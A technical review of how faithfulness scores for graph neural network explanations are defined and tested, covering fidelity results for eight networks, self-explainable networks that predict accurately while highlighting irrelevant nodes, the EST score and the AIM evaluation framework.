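*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports fidelity results for single nodes, from tests of eight networks on eight node classification datasets. The explainer was the same throughout, so the results compare networks, not explainers. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are ordinary networks, BGRL and GraphMAE first learn from unlabelled graphs, and GFT, GIT and UniGraph2 are larger models meant to transfer between many kinds of graph.

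The explainer is the plain gradient of the predicted class score, and an edge's score is the sum of the gradient's sizes at its two end nodes. Guo and colleagues masked the top 10% of edges within two hops of the target to get Fid+, then masked all the others to get Fid−. They combined the two into

$$\text{char} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Fid}^{+}\,(1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-})}{\mathrm{Fid}^{+} + (1-\mathrm{Fid}^{-})}$$

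and subtracted the same score for randomly chosen edges. The smaller of the two ingredients dominates this formula. With a Fid+ of 0.10 and a Fid− of 0.05, for example, the score is 0.18, even though the explanation is almost perfectly sufficient. The table gives the lead over random edges, multiplied by 100, for four datasets and averaged over all eight.

| Network | Cora | CiteSeer | WikiCS | Tolokers | Average of eight |
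|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFT | 30.6 | 19.5 | 63.7 | 30.2 | 31.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 30.2 | 12.0 | 51.8 | 23.6 | 27.2 |
| GIT | 21.3 | 13.6 | 53.5 | 9.9 | 24.3 |
| GCN | 11.6 | 5.4 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 14.0 |
| BGRL | 14.2 | 8.9 | 20.1 | 8.2 | 12.9 |
| GraphMAE | 12.8 | 6.6 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 11.2 |
| GAT | 11.2 | 3.4 | 25.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| UniGraph2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 24.6 | 14.2 | 9.5 |

Selecting edges by gradient did better on average than selecting them at random in all 64 combinations of network and dataset. The lead was large on most datasets only for GFT, GraphSAGE and GIT, and some of the smaller leads could be noise. On CiteSeer, the leads for GCN and UniGraph2 were smaller than their standard deviations over five training runs, and so was even GFT's lead of 19.5, which had a standard deviation of 24.

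The gradient can pick the right edges and still have only a small lead if the network barely responds to any edge, because then no ranking of edges can do much better than chance. For GAT on Tolokers, masking the top edges lowered the predicted probability by only 0.1 percentage points, and masking all the others changed it by about as little. In the benchmark's fairness tests, GAT, GraphMAE and GFT had exactly the same accuracy on the best-connected Tolokers nodes, which suggests that all three predicted the majority class for nearly all of those nodes. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded their Tox21 networks for much the same reason.

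Random edges are also a weak baseline. If a target has five neighbours and each of those has ten more, there are 55 edges within two hops, and the top 10% is five or six of them. A method that always picked the target's own five links would not need the neural network at all, and it would probably beat random edges by a wide margin, because most of the 55 edges can affect the target only through one of those five. The gradient rule is likely to pick similar edges, since the target's own features often have a large gradient, which counts towards the score of every link to the target. Testing the target's own links as a second baseline would show how much of the gradient rule's advantage over random edges comes from what the network has learned.

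The scores are defined by masking edges, but the definition doesn't specify whether masking means structural deletion or message suppression. The two can give different results for GCN and GAT, and also for GraphSAGE if it averages its neighbours. Part of GraphSAGE's lead over GCN might therefore come from how the chosen operation affects each network. Rerunning the test under both operations would show whether it does, and would also provide the missing comparison for single nodes.

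## Whether faithfulness scores detect false explanations

Even when researchers agree on how to remove an edge, a faithfulness score still depends on which edges or nodes they remove. In 2025, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues showed that changing this choice can turn the best possible score into the worst. In 2026, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues tested whether the scores detect explanations already known to be false. On some datasets, several popular scores missed nearly all of them.

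### Scores that allow different changes

Sufficiency scores change the graph outside the explanation, and necessity scores change the explanation itself.

| Score | Tests | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unf | sufficiency | set features outside the explanation to zero |
| Fid− | sufficiency | delete everything outside the explanation |
| RFid− | sufficiency | delete random edges outside the explanation |
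| Suf | sufficiency | swap everything outside the explanation for the same part of another graph |
| Fid+ | necessity | delete the whole explanation |
| RFid+ | necessity | delete random edges of the explanation |
| Nec | necessity | delete a fixed number of the explanation's edges |

RFid stands for Robust Fidelity. Suf and Nec come from Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, and the table gives Suf in the form that the 2026 study uses.

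Two sufficiency scores can completely disagree. Suppose a network labels a paper a "survey" if it has at least 20 links, whatever the linked papers contain, and an explanation includes one of a paper's 40 links. Unf sets the features of the other 39 linked papers to zero, which leaves the class unchanged, so the explanation looks perfectly sufficient. Fid− deletes the other 39 links, which changes the class, so the same explanation looks useless. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove that, for some networks and graphs, changing the set of allowed changes can move a score from one end of its range to the other.

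They also compared three networks that select a subgraph before they predict. When the test swapped the rest of the graph and removed random edges, LECI had a sufficiency of 0.81 and GSAT had 0.78. When the test only removed edges, LECI had 0.82 and GSAT had 0.84, which reversed their ranking. But these gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proof.

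Necessity scores can fail to penalise explanations that are too long. Suppose the target is at one end of a chain of papers, and a one-layer network can use only the target and the paper next to it. The correct explanation is the first link. A bad explanation lists the first ten links, nine of which cannot affect the prediction. Fid+ deletes the whole explanation, which leaves the target without neighbours in both cases, so the two explanations get the same score. RFid+ deletes each link in the explanation with a fixed probability, so the first link is equally likely to disappear in both cases and the expected scores are also the same.

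Nec can distinguish them because it deletes a fixed number of links. If it deletes one, it always removes the relevant link from the correct explanation, but only one time in ten from the long one. In an experiment with GSAT, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of links to the top 90% lowered Nec from 0.54 to 0.34, while RFid+ rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues set the number of deletions from the average graph size in the dataset. If the number depended on the individual graph, the same two-link explanation could lose one link in a graph of ten links and both in a graph of 20.

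### Ordinary and self-explainable networks

In some ordinary networks, a completely faithful explanation is useless. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They prove that in an injective network, which gives different neighbourhoods different embeddings, the only strictly faithful explanation of a node's prediction is the node's whole receptive field, whatever weights the network has learned. With a shorter explanation, some changes outside it will affect the output, so it matters a great deal which changes are tested.

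Self-explainable networks can in principle do better, because their classifier is supposed to use only the subgraph that the detector selects, but in practice they often score poorly. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, a 2023 study of four graph classification datasets, found their faithfulness far from perfect. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues later combined sufficiency and necessity in a harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two. By this measure, GSAT had a faithfulness of only 0.35 on a dataset that it classified with 100% accuracy, and 0.27 on a molecular dataset where its accuracy was 79%.

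One cause is that the detector often gives nodes outside the explanation a small weight instead of zero, so the classifier still receives information from them. Forcing these weights to zero raised the faithfulness of another network, RAGE, from 0.33 to 0.46 on both datasets without reducing its accuracy. But the same change lowered GSAT's accuracy on a set of artificial graphs from 92% to 53%, probably because networks are hard to train with weights of exactly zero.

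An explanation can have a low combined score without being misleading. For example, an explanation that names only one of two redundant nodes is sufficient, but its necessity is zero, so the harmonic mean of the two scores is also zero. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves more generally that the smallest explanation that preserves a prediction can have zero faithfulness.

### Accurate predictions with irrelevant explanations

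Azzolin, Teso and colleagues identify a more serious failure, in which a self-explainable network can be accurate while highlighting nodes that occur in every graph and so carry no evidence about the class. They illustrate this with an artificial dataset, RBGV, in which each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one unlinked green node and one unlinked violet node. The class depends only on whether there are more blue nodes than red ones.

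A detector can count the red and blue nodes itself, then highlight the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which class each highlighted node stands for. Its predictions are always right, but the explanation omits the red and blue nodes, which contain the evidence, so a user would wrongly conclude that green and violet nodes have something to do with the class.

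Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that a false explanation consisting of a single uninformative node can reach the lowest possible loss in five self-explainable designs, including GSAT and SMGNN. Most of these designs reward accurate predictions and small explanations, and no explanation is smaller than a single node. The proof assumes the detector marks each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant, and that every graph contains one such uninformative node for each class. A second proof extends the argument to uninformative subgraphs that differ from graph to graph. The proofs show that the training objective permits false explanations, but not how often training will produce them.

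### The rejection ratio

Earlier studies checked faithfulness scores against planted patterns or against explanations made progressively more random. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues instead tested the scores on accurate networks they had built to give explanations known to be false. Besides RBGV, they used MNISTsp (handwritten digits turned into graphs), MUTAG (4,337 molecules, some of which cause mutations) and SST2P (short texts with positive or negative sentiment).

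To compare scores with different scales, they turned each score into a decision to accept or reject. For a set D of graphs G with explanations R, the rejection ratio of a sufficiency score is

$$\mathrm{RejRatio}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\ \max_{G'\in\mathcal I}\ \mathbf 1\{f(G')\neq f(G)\}.$$

Here f gives the network's predicted class, and $\mathcal I$ contains the changed graphs that the score allows. The term inside the sum is 1, meaning the score rejects the explanation, if at least one change alters the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Necessity scores instead reject an explanation if at least one change leaves the prediction unchanged. Scores that sample their changes get 50 tries per explanation.

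This rule is much stricter than averaging over changes. If 5% of changes alter the prediction, the average would be 0.05, but 50 tries would have a 92% chance of finding at least one such change. A high rejection ratio is therefore meaningful only if the score also accepts good explanations. To check this, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built networks for RBGV and MNISTsp whose explanations contained all the relevant information. The table gives the percentage of explanations rejected for SMGNN, with a dash where there is no result.

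| Score | RBGV, false | MNISTsp, false | MUTAG, false | SST2P, false | RBGV, complete | MNISTsp, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12 | 88 | 59 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| RFid− | 0 | 99 | 72 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Suf | 0 | 99 | 99 | 14 | 76 | 75 |
| CF | 5 | 92 | 55 | 23 | 14 | 93 |
| Fid+ | 20 | 58 | 5 | 44 | – | – |
| RFid+ | – | 75 | 65 | – | – | – |
| Nec | – | 55 | 57 | – | – | – |
| EST | 48 | 100 | 96 | 54 | 1 | 1 |

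CF adds noise to the detector's relevance scores. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose a new score, EST. On MUTAG, Suf rejected 99% of the false explanations, EST rejected 96%, and Fid+ rejected 5%. On RBGV, Suf rejected none and EST rejected 48%.

Suf's result on MUTAG looks slightly better than EST's, but Suf may be rejecting almost every explanation there. Complete explanations were tested on only two datasets, not including MUTAG, and Suf rejected about three quarters of them. On RBGV, Suf accepted every false explanation and rejected most of the complete ones, which is the opposite of what a faithfulness score should do.

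This happens because Suf takes the replacement from another graph of the same class. If the explanation is a green node, the replacement has a red majority, so the prediction stays the same and Suf accepts the explanation. Now suppose the explanation correctly lists all three red nodes in a graph with three red and two blue. If the replacement comes from a graph with 60 red and 50 blue nodes whose explanation also lists all the red ones, it contains only the 50 blue nodes. The combined graph then has a blue majority, so the prediction changes and Suf rejects the explanation.

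The other scores fail for different reasons. RFid− deletes edges, which cannot change the number of red and blue nodes. Fid− keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes, the result is a tie, which the example network assigns to the same class as a red majority. Necessity scores fail because the classifier needs the green node, if only to read the detector's output. Deleting that node disrupts the prediction, so the explanation appears necessary. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity also fails, since the green node passes both Fid− and Fid+.

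### EST and the explanations it misses

EST, the Extension Sufficiency Test, keeps the explanation R and tries different combinations of everything else in the graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G),f(G')\big).$$

The distance d measures how much the output changes, and G′ can be any subgraph that contains R. In the example with three red and two blue nodes, keeping the green node and deleting two red ones leaves a blue majority. The prediction changes even though the explanation is intact, so EST rejects the explanation. EST does better than the other scores because it deletes both nodes and edges and uses partial as well as complete deletions.

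EST samples 50 subgraphs because there are far too many to try them all. For each sample, it keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges. This works well when the two colours are nearly balanced. With 41 red and 40 blue nodes, about 41% of samples have a blue majority, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one. With 60 red and 20 blue nodes, only about one sample in 700,000 has a blue majority, although deleting all the red nodes would reveal the problem.

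This probably explains many of the misses on RBGV. For GSAT on that dataset, drawing more samples raised EST's rejection ratio from 49% to about 65%, while the other scores did not improve or levelled off at around 17%. Searching for harmful deletions instead of sampling at random might find more.

When EST includes every subgraph, it accepts an explanation only if no deletion outside that explanation can change the predicted class. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues leave open whether such an explanation could still be false, but this seems possible in a graph with three red nodes and no blue ones. No deletion can produce a blue majority, so the green node would pass as an explanation even under the complete test. EST cannot detect this error because it never adds anything to the graph.

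It also accepts explanations that include too much, since the whole graph is always sufficient. But it may reject a faithful explanation because a reduced graph is unlike the training data. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to mislead a user with a false explanation. EST rejected at most 7% of complete explanations in the two datasets where they could check, so false alarms were rare there.

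False explanations that look right to people are also difficult for the scores to detect. In a test on digit images, even the best score missed about half of them. The explanations highlighted the digit, although the networks also relied heavily on two coloured patches. Swapping the patches' colours reduced accuracy from almost 100% to below 4%. For SMGNN, RFid− rejected none of these explanations, and Fid− and EST each rejected 51%. For GSAT, RFid− rejected 16%, Fid− 45% and EST 54%.

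### False explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also trained networks with their usual objectives and measured how often EST rejected the explanations. The table gives the percentages but omits two DIR networks with low accuracy.

| Dataset | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 59.3 | 70.2 | 86.8 |
| MNISTsp | 2.4 | – | 99.5 |
| MUTAG | 64.5 | – | 75.2 |
| SST2P | 0.0 | 49.5 | 4.3 |

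In seven of the ten combinations, EST rejected about half or more of the explanations. Some of the rejected explanations were as irrelevant as the known-false ones. In one run on RBGV, SMGNN highlighted the green and violet nodes for one class. EST rejected 99% of these explanations, while Fid− rejected none. On MNISTsp, SMGNN highlighted the background instead of the digit, and on SST2P, DIR often highlighted commas and full stops.

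But the table does not show how often explanations were false in this sense, because EST also rejects explanations that are relevant but incomplete. On RBGV, GSAT usually highlighted one red node for a red majority and one blue node for a blue majority. These colours do matter, but highlighting a single node does not show that the network has to count the nodes of each colour. A rate of zero can also be misleading, since on SST2P GSAT highlighted the entire text, which is sufficient but explains nothing.

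The training settings also favoured very small explanations. For DIR on RBGV, for instance, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues reduced the share of selected nodes from 50% to 1%. The results show that false explanations can arise unintentionally, but not how common they are with typical settings.

### What carries over to node predictions

All these tests used graph classification. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues argue that the failure also occurs in node classification, giving the example of a network that classifies each node by whether it has more red or blue neighbours. A detector could again encode the answer by choosing a green or a violet node. This is plausible for self-explainable networks, but Azzolin, Teso and colleagues did not test it. The rejection rates might be quite different, because deleting an edge would now remove a neighbour from the count. RFid− could therefore detect false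 explanations that it misses on RBGV.

The 2026 results are harder to extend to post-hoc explainers, because an ordinary GCN does not read the explanation before making its prediction, so the explainer cannot pass the class to it. Post-hoc explanations can still be false for other reasons, and faithfulness scores can miss them in some of the same ways. For example, if an explainer for a two-layer GCN names only a paper three hops from the target, the explanation must be wrong, because that paper is outside the receptive field. But Fid− keeps the target itself, so the explanation appears sufficient if the target's own words lead to the same class. Fid+ would catch the error, since deleting the distant paper changes nothing. Necessity scores such as Fid+ may therefore be more useful for ordinary networks than the 2026 results suggest.

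Researchers use faithfulness scores to compare explanations of node predictions. *BAGEL* applies the noise-based RDT-Fidelity to these predictions and finds that gradient methods score lowest. GNNExplainer scores higher on that measure, but has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness on film reviews, where the network classifies whole graphs. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) makes tiny changes to a node's features, occasionally rewires its links, and averages the difference between the network's predictions and those based on the explanation. It also derives theoretical upper bounds on the unfaithfulness of several explainers by this measure. These rankings and bounds don't show that a faithfulness score would reject a false explanation.

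*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested post-hoc explainers on node and edge tasks and found a clear relationship between existing fidelity scores and its own two measures, Pertinence and Effective Compactness. This agreement is reassuring only if the existing scores work, since two scores can both miss the same false explanations.

A direct test for nodes could start with a linear network, where each neighbour's contribution can be calculated exactly. Researchers could write false explanations that list only neighbours with zero contribution, mix these with correct explanations, and count how many of each a score rejects. They would need to keep the degree weights fixed. Until a comparable test exists for the explainer and network in question, the 2026 rejection ratios should not be treated as error rates for post-hoc explanations of nodes.

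### Reporting several criteria together

Each score can miss something, so one option is to report several. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) proposes AIM, a framework with ten criteria and no overall score. Two measure agreement with known correct explanations, one for local explanations and one for global. Five more concern local explanations: sufficiency, necessity, stability when node features change, stability when edges change, and consistency between repeated runs. The last three check whether global explanations are redundant and whether changing them also changes the local ones.

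Evaluating explanations on separate criteria can reveal problems that a single score would hide. Proszewska and Siddharth tested networks that compare parts of a graph with small learned graphs or prototypes, which also serve as global explanations. Altering these patterns barely changed the local explanations, which suggests that the networks may not use the patterns as intended. The local explanations also varied considerably between runs.

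AIM's sufficiency criterion resembles EST because it samples subgraphs that contain the explanation, but it measures how often the prediction stays the same instead of looking for the worst case. If one subgraph in 20 changes the class, the explanation scores 0.95, whereas EST rejects it if it finds that subgraph. Proszewska and Siddharth also choose the cut-off for each explanation method to maximise either agreement with the known answer or the sum of sufficiency and necessity, so the reported values for those criteria are probably optimistic.

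AIM was designed for graph classification, though Proszewska and Siddharth expect it to need only minor changes for other tasks. A false explanation could score well on several of its criteria. In RBGV, for example, changing edges never affects the number of red and blue nodes, so a detector that always highlights the green node whenever red nodes are the majority would get a perfect score for stability under edge changes.
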